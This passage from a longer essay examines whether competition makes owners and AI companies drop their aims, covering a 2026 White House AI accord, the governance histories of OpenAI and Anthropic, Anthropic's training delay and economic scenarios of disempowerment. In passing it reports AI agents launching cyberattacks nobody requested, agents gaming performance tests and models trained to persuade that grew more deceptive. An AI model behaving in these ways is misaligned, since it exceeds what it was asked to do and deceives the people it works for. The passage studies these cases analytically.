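An owner can also escape competition by owning all the competing firms. If one person owned both potteries in the example, short hours at both would be worth £2,000 to him, compared with £1,600 for any other choice, so he would not need a law to make him choose short hours. Likewise, a monopolist in The AI Layoff Trap would bear the whole $60 loss in sales, so he would not replace a worker to save $40.

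But a monopoly frees an owner to pursue whatever he wants. A pottery monopolist who did not care about children could work them long hours and charge more for his pots, whereas the Factory Acts limited children's hours whatever the owner's character. A monopolist in a single industry would also ignore any harm to other industries, including the sales they lost when he automated jobs and his former workers had less to spend.

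Agreements between competitors can have some of the same effects as monopoly. When the Blackburn mills worked shorter hours, they produced less cloth, which would tend to raise its price. Competition law now forbids many agreements to restrict output, so companies that want to limit themselves jointly may need a government's help even if they trust one another.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on the safety of the most advanced AI models. The accord falls between the potters' "scheme of agreement" and an Act of Parliament. It is voluntary but "morally binding", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), and leaves room for federal legislation later. It calls for safety controls,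 internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

The companies' promises had no deadlines until they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Faisal reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) that each company has until 31 December to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Companies face no penalty for missing the deadline. Stan adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that standards for the controls and reviews by company boards are due in January.

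Without a fine, the accord doesn't change a company's choice the way the Factory Acts did, but it may still have some effect. If companies learn what the auditors find at their rivals, they will know whether those rivals are keeping their word, which is what the two potters needed to know. A company that ignored the accord might also embarrass itself or help bring about a stricter law.

The accord leaves companies free to compete in most other ways. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company can hire an auditor and still develop its next model as fast as possible, much as the richer Blackburn mills expanded while working shorter hours. Developers that did not sign, including all those based outside the United States, have made no commitments under it.

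Hiring an auditor costs little compared with developing an advanced model, so the December deadline is a weak test. A harder test would come if an auditor objected to a model just before its release, while a competitor was about to release its own.

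## Have AI companies founded for other purposes kept them?

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the six companies in the White House accord, began with a stated purpose other than profit. OpenAI's founders wanted AI to benefit everyone, and Anthropic's wanted to show that a company could build it carefully. Both have since rewritten rules they set for themselves, and their leaders have often given competition as a reason.

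### OpenAI needs more than donors can give

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. They announced that it would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and that donors had pledged $1 billion. OpenAI later said it had received only about $130 million. A board of directors controlled the laboratory, and nobody could take its profits.

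In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI said its main duty was to humanity. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and feared that a race to build it could leave nobody time for safety precautions. OpenAI promised that if another careful project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. But it also said that it had to be at the cutting edge itself, because giving advice about safety would not be enough.

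According to emails that OpenAI published in 2024, the founders had already discussed setting up a for-profit company in 2017 because they expected to need far more computing power than donations would buy. OpenAI says that Musk wanted a majority of the shares and control of the board. The others refused, and he left in February 2018. That December he warned them that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough to compete with Google, and that they needed billions a year.

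In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money but limited their returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI said it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later.

The limit lasted until 2025. OpenAI said in December 2024 that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors wanted ordinary shares. Altman told employees the following May that the limit had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate, but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose.

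| OpenAI's form | Reason given | Money | Who appointed the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit, 2015 | To be free of the need for a return | About $130 million in donations | The non-profit's board |
| Company with limited returns, 2019 | To pay for computing power and staff | $1 billion from Microsoft, with more later | The non-profit's board |
| Public benefit corporation, 2025 | To offer investors ordinary shares | A $40 billion funding round, part of which depended on the change | The non-profit, which kept about 26 per cent of the shares |

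OpenAI originally planned to give its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, a large shareholding but no control. It dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states. The foundation now appoints the company's directors while holding about a quarter of the shares, much as the Carlsberg Foundation can control its brewery with a minority of the capital.

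### A board that could not use its power

The non-profit's directors had used their control once, with little success. In November 2023 they fired Altman on a Friday. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and he was rehired within the week. Three of the four directors who had removed him then left the board. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, calls the firing and rehiring "The Blip".

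Competition affected the outcome at OpenAI through the market for staff, not through the loss of customers to a cheaper rival. The employees' threat to leave was credible only if another company would hire nearly all of them. Many also had shares to sell in a planned deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but standing by that decision would have left them with almost no staff. They lost their positions in a dispute over how to run OpenAI, which makes this a clearer case of displacement than any of the company's changes of legal form.

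### Who controls Anthropic?

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, including Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president. They made it a public benefit corporation. According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, the company's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

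Anthropic also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and may elect a majority of its directors. The founders vote on most other matters through a single special share, described in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes and no right to profits, and the company cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the public shareholders, so investors could decide matters on which the founders disagree.

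The founders have thus avoided what happened to the spinner who sold ordinary shares to enlarge his mill. Lichtenberg's figures imply that together they own about a tenth of the company, yet they can outvote everyone else. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that founders and employees can together overrule the trust. He regards the trust as a good governance body rather than one concerned with AI safety.

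Investors therefore cannot use their votes to make Anthropic go faster, but it still needs their money. Mowshowitz reports that before the public offering it had raised $141 billion, had $131 billion left, and had committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power. That commitment equals roughly twelve years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. The offering in November raised a record sum of more than $81 billion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

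Anthropic can meet commitments this large only if its revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep supplying capital. It chose to make them, as a mill owner chooses to borrow, but they limit its later choices. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as a claim that the business will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Amodei has called the extreme form of this process dangerous.

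### A promise to pause

Anthropic had a version of its model Claude ready in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

A rival can defeat some of a company's aims without costing it any money. A company that holds back a model to avoid speeding up the whole industry achieves little once somebody else releases a similar one, whereas a baker who closes on Sundays gets her day of rest even if the chain across the street stays open. The AI company might then drop its restraint even if it could afford to continue.

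Anthropic used similar reasoning to drop a more important promise. In September 2023 it had adopted a policy of pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it gave up the commitment to do this alone. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company still said it would delay development if it was in the lead and thought the risk of a catastrophe was significant.

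In the same week, Anthropic kept to a different principle. It refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI quickly made its own agreement with the department, on terms that it said included similar limits. Anthropic could refuse work it objected to regardless of what OpenAI did, but it could not slow the industry without OpenAI's help. Under competition, owners may be more likely to keep aims that concern their own conduct than aims that concern the state of the world.

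### The delay of November 2026

In 2026, Amodei changed his mind about slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published that September, he recalled that calls for a pause had made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He reconsidered because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, but he thought limits on the rate of progress would require the whole industry to coordinate.

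He went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlined a law to regulate the most advanced AI and described what Anthropic was already doing on its own. The company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text, by at least six weeks. The new date is January, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wanted time to make the model behave more as its developers intend and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.

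Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the training delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he was willing to extend it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new leading model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used a model to estimate that the training delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thought this slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. If the company kept up the 14-day wait through the period of fastest progress, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research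 by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate when AI would become far more capable than people. A 14-day wait postponed that by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates rest on one model, so their agreement does not make either much more certain.

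The estimate of 2 to 3 days also does not measure whether the delay serves its stated purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights hard to steal, it gains that protection even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later than they would have without the delay.

### The case against the companies

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, joined a public attack on the company, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signatories "a rare coalition". They say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and employees, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that would benefit it.

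They disagree about much else. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, notes that they include a leading campaigner for faster AI development, known online as Beff Jezos. Another is Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize in economics and helped develop the theory that defines ownership by control.

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to make modern AI possible, had made a broader appeal to employees in October, in *'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (Bengio, 2026). He accepted that the companies' chief executives face real constraints from shareholders, from the pursuit of profit and from "the race they believe themselves to be in". But he rejected the argument that each must reach self-improving AI before somebody worse does. Altman had told the United Nations Security Council that there was a choice to make, but Bengio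 thought the chief executives were not behaving as if they believed it.

Amodei answers such criticism by arguing that competition can also improve behaviour. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He also argues that stopping would let authoritarian states build the technology first and would sacrifice its benefits. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Parekh reports that Altman and the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's September proposal on the day it appeared. Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, however, had objected to the idea two days earlier.

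The recruiting explanation is plausible, since skilled researchers are scarce and many of them care about safety. If a reputation for caution attracts staff, even a company that wants only growth has a reason to be cautious, at least where recruits can see it. This is why Anthropic's critics and admirers can draw opposite conclusions from the same practice. Expensive precautions that outsiders never hear about would be better evidence of what a company's leaders value.

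Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up everyone else. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that the strategy can also work from second place, as Amodei admits in a footnote. If so, Anthropic's mission gives it less reason to be first than its leaders suggest.

### Forced, chosen or wanted from the start?

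Many people inside the industry describe the pressure much as Marx did. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international tools for slowing AI development. It says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety, because falling behind would harm it too much. The Staffordshire potters said nearly the same about children's working hours, though the potters were owners and the people cited here are mostly employees.

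OpenAI's history partly supports this view. It changed its structure each time the old one could not bring in nearly as much money as its leaders thought they needed, which they judged by comparison with Google and later with several other rivals. But the laboratory would have survived with less money. The Allen Institute for AI, founded a year before OpenAI, has remained a non-profit and still publishes its own models, although it has never led the field. Bengio's own non-profit, LawZero, has more than $200 million from the Canadian and German governments, while Anthropic has raised about 700 times as much.

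A mill owner who falls behind his competitors may lose his mill, whereas a non-profit AI laboratory that falls behind loses its influence over how others build AI. Competition forced OpenAI to change only because its leaders were determined to stay at the front, which they had already declared necessary to its mission in their 2018 charter. Anthropic's founders made a similar bet. To that extent, the leaders of both companies wanted growth from the start, as a means to other goals.

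They may also have wanted it for its own sake, though this is much harder to establish. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away most of a fortune worth about $20 billion at the offering price. If they do, that is evidence against a simple desire for money, but weaker evidence against the charge in the statement, which concerns power. According to Lichtenberg, the special share would let each founder keep a say in the controlling vote even after giving away 98 per cent of their stock. Founders would want such a share whether they meant to protect the mission from investors or simply to stay in charge.

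Values and beliefs can change gradually as well. Bengio writes that he used to believe what he needed to believe to carry on with work he loved. He also quotes Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September, on the "almost resignation" of colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and tried only to make their own work safe. People who believe nobody can slow down will not try to, so the belief can have the same effect as real compulsion.

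Private records from before each decision would help to separate these explanations. If leaders had planned to drop a promise before any rival threatened them, competition would look more like an excuse. How they act when the pressure eases would be better evidence. Dasdan contrasts the prisoner's dilemma with the Stag Hunt, in which each player prefers restraint as long as the others show it too. If the AI companies are in a Stag Hunt, as their leaders' support for slowing down suggests, a delay that rivals can verify should lead some of them to delay too. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, the rivals will use the six weeks to catch up. If a company continues at full speed after its competitors have verifiably slowed, its leaders can no longer claim that competition forces them to.

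Amodei's request for a law that would bind his own company fits the view that he feels constrained. But like the potters' petition, it is weaker evidence than it looks, because audits and waiting periods may burden a large company less than a newcomer trying to catch up.

### What six weeks can and cannot buy

The delay counts against the strongest version of Marx's claim, in which an owner must put everything he has into growth. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, the delay could halve Anthropic's lead and still leave it in front. A company three months behind the leader would have less reason to think it could risk the same delay.

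Investors did not punish Anthropic either. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Other news may have moved the price, and investors may have thought that six weeks would cost the company very little.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait almost worthless. He compares it to a driver lost in fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Amodei's September essay supports a milder form of this complaint. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. Even by Gould and Bostock's estimate, the 14-day wait would provide about a tenth of a year.

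Anthropic might well survive if it stopped training new models for a year. It had $131 billion in hand before the public offering, and its outside shareholders cannot vote out its founders. But customers and researchers could leave for competitors, the company would still have to pay for computing power, and it would probably no longer be among the leaders. Its rivals might reach the same dangerous capabilities only slightly later than if it had never stopped.

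## Would owners of obedient AI keep their own goals?

Much of the case for slowing AI development rests on the fear that AI will not do what its developers intend. Suppose that somebody solves this problem and every AI system becomes obedient, meaning that it does what its owner intends. Competition could still keep an owner from getting what she wants, because her rivals would have obedient AI too.

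Markets give owners some reason to want obedience. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert computing power to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without producing working software. Diversion lowers profit, so an owner may pay for checks that limit the diversion. Wage changes also discourage it. When AI does less useful work, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. The remaining useful work then becomes more profitable, which gives an agent that also values profit a reason to do more of it. This effect weakens if diversion raises the risk of a loss that affects every firm.

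All these pressures work through profit, so they would not help an owner whose AI earned as much as possible but neglected her other aims.

### Losing influence without a rebellion

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose control of their societies by small steps even if no AI ever tried to seize power. They called this gradual disempowerment. In their view, economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they needed people to function. A government that gets its taxes from AI profits instead of wages has much less reason to listen to its citizens.

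As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most tasks, managers and officials come under pressure to leave people out of decisions. Those who resist eventually lose their positions to those who do not, much like Weber's manufacturer who goes against the rules of the market. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend those profits on influencing governments and public opinion, which makes the companies harder to restrain.

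Workers would lose their influence first. In a model by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), AGI can do all economically valuable work with enough computing power. Wages end up matching the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* concludes that such AI would entrench existing powers and give society less reason to care about everyone else, so on this view owners have the least to fear.

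*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic part of Kulveit's argument unconvincing for a similar reason. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital, and capable AI could invest the income for them. Other critics add that owners who stay informed can redirect their AI whenever they dislike the results. A shareholder who wants to fund art could do so, as rich shareholders do now.

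But an owner who is able to redirect her AI may lose out to competitors if she does. The Staffordshire pottery owners were in a similar position. They knew that long hours harmed children and could have shortened them at any time, but they would have risked losing business to rivals who didn't. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* predicts that people will voluntarily and gradually hand over power, even after developers have learned to make AI do what its user wants.

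Kulveit has since criticised the economics behind much of this debate. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, he complains that economists usually model a world after AGI by changing a few numbers and assuming that the basic structure of society stays the same. The assumption that matters most for owners is that courts and governments will keep protecting their property.

### Spending when capital does all the work

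Full automation could greatly speed up the loss of wealth share suffered by the owner who built cottages for his workers.

At present, capital earns less and labour earns more as capital becomes plentiful, because a worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think this partial check on accumulation will fail once robots can use the hammers. The French economist Thomas Piketty had argued that wealth tends to concentrate without limit unless taxes, wars or spendthrift heirs intervene. Trammell and Patel think this was not true in the past but probably will be in the future.

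They also expect returns on capital to be many times higher than 5 per cent. The owner who built cottages took 200 years to fall from half of the joint wealth to 13 per cent. If capital earned 30 per cent a year instead of 5, the same fall would take about 40 years.

A single gift could also set an owner back permanently. Suppose two owners have $10 million each and one gives half of his away. If both then reinvest everything at the same return, the giver will always hold a third of their combined wealth. Today he or his children might catch up by working or founding a company, but they could no longer do so once AI does the work of both employees and entrepreneurs.

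He might even fall further behind, because large fortunes often earn more than small ones. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010. Fast-growing companies also tend to stay private, which keeps most small investors out. Private firms now hold 19 per cent of American corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000.

Inequality could therefore become extreme. Economists measure it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and close to 1 if one person has nearly all of it. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest a figure such as 0.95 under full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

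They expect the future to belong to people who start out rich, save nearly everything, take the right amount of risk and bind themselves and their heirs to carry on. The right amount is roughly that given by the Kelly rule, a formula for making wealth grow as fast as possible over the long run. For example, someone with a 60 per cent chance of winning an even-odds bet should stake a fifth of his wealth each time. If he stakes much more he will probably ruin himself, and if he stakes much less he will fall behind.

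Unselfish owners could accumulate wealth too. American foundations must generally spend 5 per cent of their assets each year, but one that earned a 30 per cent return could spend that much and still grow by about 25 per cent. A charity might end up with a large share of the economy if it spent slowly, but not if it spent its money on urgent needs.

A law could reduce this advantage of waiting. Trammell and Patel mention a rule that would make owners spend a minimum share of their wealth each year. They propose it to limit inequality, but it would also work like the Factory Acts. If the minimum were 10 per cent, an owner who already wanted to spend that much on hospitals would not fall behind her rivals, because they would have to spend the same share on something.

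Such a law, like the progressive tax on capital that they prefer, would need international support because owners can invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. At a 5 per cent return, he will have twice as much capital there as in the other after around a decade. At 100 per cent, it takes no more than a year.

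Some critics doubt that people would keep the capital at all. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) accepts that humanity could live off the profits of an AI economy, but does not expect this to happen by default if the economy is competitive, even if people own everything at the start. In a comment on *Capital in the 22nd Century*, one of the people behind the gradual disempowerment argument agrees, saying that new kinds of capital would appear quickly and AIs would know better than people which were worth owning.

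The argument is much weaker if AI is obedient, since an owner's AI would use its knowledge on her behalf. Obedience would protect her capital from her own AI, but not from other owners, who would have an advantage over her if their systems were better.

### How much can an owner supervise?

Suppose a company's AI makes 10,000 decisions a day about prices, purchases and repairs. An owner who works eight hours a day and spends five minutes checking each decision can check 96 of them, or about 1 per cent. If she insists on approving them all, nearly all of them wait for her, and customers go to a company whose owner lets his AI act without approval.

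Obedient AI gives her a better option, which is to explain what she cares about and ask to see only the cases that affect it. A baker who believes in a day of rest needs to say so only once. The delay matters more to an owner who cannot say what she wants until she sees the case, or who thinks a person ought to make the decision. A newspaper owner who wants human editors to weigh every story will always publish later than a rival who does not.

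*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, distinguishes deferring to AI from being disempowered, which can mean acting against one's own values. An owner who defers to an AI that understands her may have given up only the work. But the study warns that teams of people and AI could produce work that departs from human values and still outcompete people working alone. Important work would then drift away from what people want. The study offers this conditional warning as a link to Kulveit's scenario, not as a finding about companies.

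### Language models that learn to win customers

An owner may also ask her AI to win customers and never check how it does so. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what language models learn when they are trained to win over an audience. The title refers to an essay that used the god Moloch as a symbol of destructive competition.

El and Zou used two small models, Qwen and Llama, whose weights anyone can download. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from political candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each model wrote two versions of a message, and 20 invented characters, played by another model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the winning version. In one variant, they also trained it to predict the characters' comments.

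They then tested the models on new products, candidates and articles, and used another model to look for false or harmful content. The table shows the results for the variant with comments.

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign statements with disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
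| Campaign statements with populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Posts that encourage harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Posts with disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. After training, one sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description had not mentioned. El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as 188.6 per cent more disinformation in Qwen's posts, but most of the problems remained uncommon.

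The training made the messages more persuasive, though Qwen's pitches hardly improved. Llama's new pitches won about 56 per cent of contests against those of the original model. El and Zou also showed such pairs to people, who preferred the new pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, again 56 per cent.

These models were not strictly obedient. Their instructions were to stay truthful, but their training rewarded something else. An owner who wants honest advertising but rewards her AI only for sales may get less honesty than she asked for, even without pressure from competitors.

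The results also suggest that honesty would have lost the owner very few sales. Training raised the share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if each of those extra pitches had won a contest it would otherwise have lost, they would explain only 0.3 of the 5.9 points that Llama gained. An owner whose checks caught most of the false pitches could have thrown those out and kept nearly all the extra sales. Llama's posts even became both more popular and more accurate. *Moloch's Bargain* is therefore better evidence of what can happen when owners delegate carelessly than of what competition forces attentive owners to do.

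An AI instructed only to make money would fit Marx's idea of personified capital better than any Manchester manufacturer did, because it would have no desire for luxuries. Its owner could change its instructions, as long as she still wanted to. The comment on *Capital in the 22nd Century* points out that economists usually treat people's preferences as fixed, although culture shapes them. If most of what she reads and watches comes from AI that other companies have trained to hold her attention, she may come to want different things, and her own AI would carry out her new wishes as obediently as the old ones.

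### Copying the strategy that wins

An owner with unusual goals may have a simple defence. She could do whatever her most ambitious rival does and pursue her own goals later. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the idea behind this in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019).

Christiano compared people with AI that does not share their values. He assumed that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the distant future, a similarly sized group of people could use an analogous one. They would gain a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning resources they could later use for whatever they wanted.

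The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any move and then follow that strategy as though he had gone second. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have such a strategy.

Suppose one owner wants only to grow and another wants to build a cathedral. If the best way to grow is to reinvest all profits in new robots, the second owner can do the same, with her AI working out how. She loses nothing if the cathedral can wait. This fits Blume and Easley's finding that markets can select for patience without selecting for selfishness. Christiano imagined a user telling her AI to earn money for her while keeping the business and its earnings under her control.

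Wei Dai, who debated the idea with Christiano, saw a tension between doing what a user wants now and competing well in the long run. The user may not understand a rival's best moves well enough to copy them. She may also care less about the distant future than the rival does, and an AI that respected this would leave the rival with more influence over that future. Christiano replied that he meant an AI that follows what its user would want on reflection, which includes gathering resources whose value she cannot yet see. He shared the worry that people might give their resources to an AI that merely seemed like a good idea at the time.

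Copying can also fail because the winning strategy endangers something the owner cares about. Critics have constructed games in which this happens. Suppose two owners can each release a risky technology that has a 60 per cent chance of winning the whole market and a 40 per cent chance of ruining everyone. The first owner values her own win at 3, the second owner's win at 2 and ruin at 0. The second values his own win at 3 and everything else at 0. If neither releases the technology, each has an even chance of winning.

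She moves first. If she holds back, he will release the technology, because a 60 per cent chance of winning is worth 1.8 to him and an even chance only 1.5. His release would be worth 1.2 to her. Releasing it herself is worth 1.8 to her, but giving up and letting him win is worth 2, so she gives up. She is able to copy him, but she cares too much about the risk to everyone else to do so.

### Keeping a founder's values

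Waiting helps only if the owner or her successor still wants the cathedral when the wait is over. Heirs and managers often want something else, as the history of the Quaker chocolate firms suggests. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could remove this problem.

An institution could store its founder's goals in an AI that had discussed them with her at length, and consult it about cases she had never imagined. Joseph Rowntree's successors could not ask what he would have thought of KitKat's advertisements. The institution could also keep several copies of the AI and follow the majority. If each of three copies has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault, the chance that most are faulty is about 3 in a million.

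An AI might still change its values as it learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could regularly restart it from a tested version, or have a fresh copy check the decisions of a more experienced one. Finnveden and colleagues think such institutions could pursue a wide variety of goals for at least millions of years. They claim this is feasible, but not that it is likely. They also warn that people could preserve bad values in the same way, and that an institution trying to avoid changing its views might suppress new ideas.

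An owner whose values are preserved can still lose her position. An AI could have preserved Rowntree's distrust of advertising for a century while Cadbury took all his customers. Finnveden and colleagues cite a then unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which indicated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Apparently, rivals and rebels remove many rulers before they can die of old age.

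Their scenario of very long stability therefore includes an end to competition. A large majority of the world's economic and military powers would have to set up an institution and let it defend itself. It could then stop anyone from building a rival. Without rivals, it could also run slow and expensive checks on its own AI, which a company in a competitive market might have to skip. The institution would resemble the single company that Marx described as the limit of centralisation, except that its founders could choose almost any purpose for it.

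Owners who disagree might not have to fight over that purpose. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that they could jointly design AI to carry out a compromise and give it the power to enforce the terms. With a similar AI as inspector, each of the two potters would have known that the other could not cheat. Their informal agreement gave them no such assurance. But they would still have had to agree on the terms, and a potter who expected to win outright would have had little reason to do so.

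### Goals that cannot wait

An owner who postpones her goals needs secure property. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a government, an invader or a thief takes her fortune, she has about a 60 per cent chance of still owning it after 50 years. With a yearly risk of 2 per cent, that falls to about 36 per cent. She might reasonably prefer to spend the money while she has it.

She also needs goals that will still be worth pursuing later, and many are not.

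| What the owner wants | If she waits 20 years |
|---|---|
| A cathedral | She can build a larger one |
| Shorter hours for her employees | They have retired, or AI has replaced them |
| Food for people who are hungry now | They have gone hungry, and some have died |
| Slower development of AI | The AI already exists |

The higher the return on investment, the more an owner gives up by spending now. At 30 per cent a year, $1 million grows to about $190 million in 20 years, so an owner who pays for one meal today gives up about 190 meals then, if food costs the same. That is a strong reason to wait if she cares equally about everyone who will ever be hungry, but not if she wants to help the people she can see, because the extra meals will come too late for them.

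Spending on a present goal costs her more in the long run if it grows with her fortune. Suppose she and a rival each have $100 million and earn 30 per cent a year, and the rival reinvests everything. If she spends $6 million a year on a free clinic, her share of their joint wealth falls from half to about 44 per cent and stays there, because the $6 million becomes a shrinking part of her income. If she instead gives a fifth of her income to the poor each year, she also starts with $6 million, but her share falls to 28 per cent after 20 years and to less than 9 per cent after 50.

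An owner with obedient AI and secure property could therefore look after a particular group of people for as long as she liked. It would be much harder for her to keep giving the poor a fixed share of a growing economy, because that would also take a fixed share of her growth.

The owner who waits must also decide when to start spending. The cathedral-builder can stop accumulating once she has enough money for her building, because she does not mind who owns the rest of the economy. Someone who wants to change how the whole economy treats people has no such stopping point, because if her rivals are still growing after 20 years, every dollar she spends will reduce her influence just as it would have at the start. Unless the owners agree to stop or one of them wins, she has to go on accumulating, and her behavior will look the same as that of an owner who wants only to accumulate.
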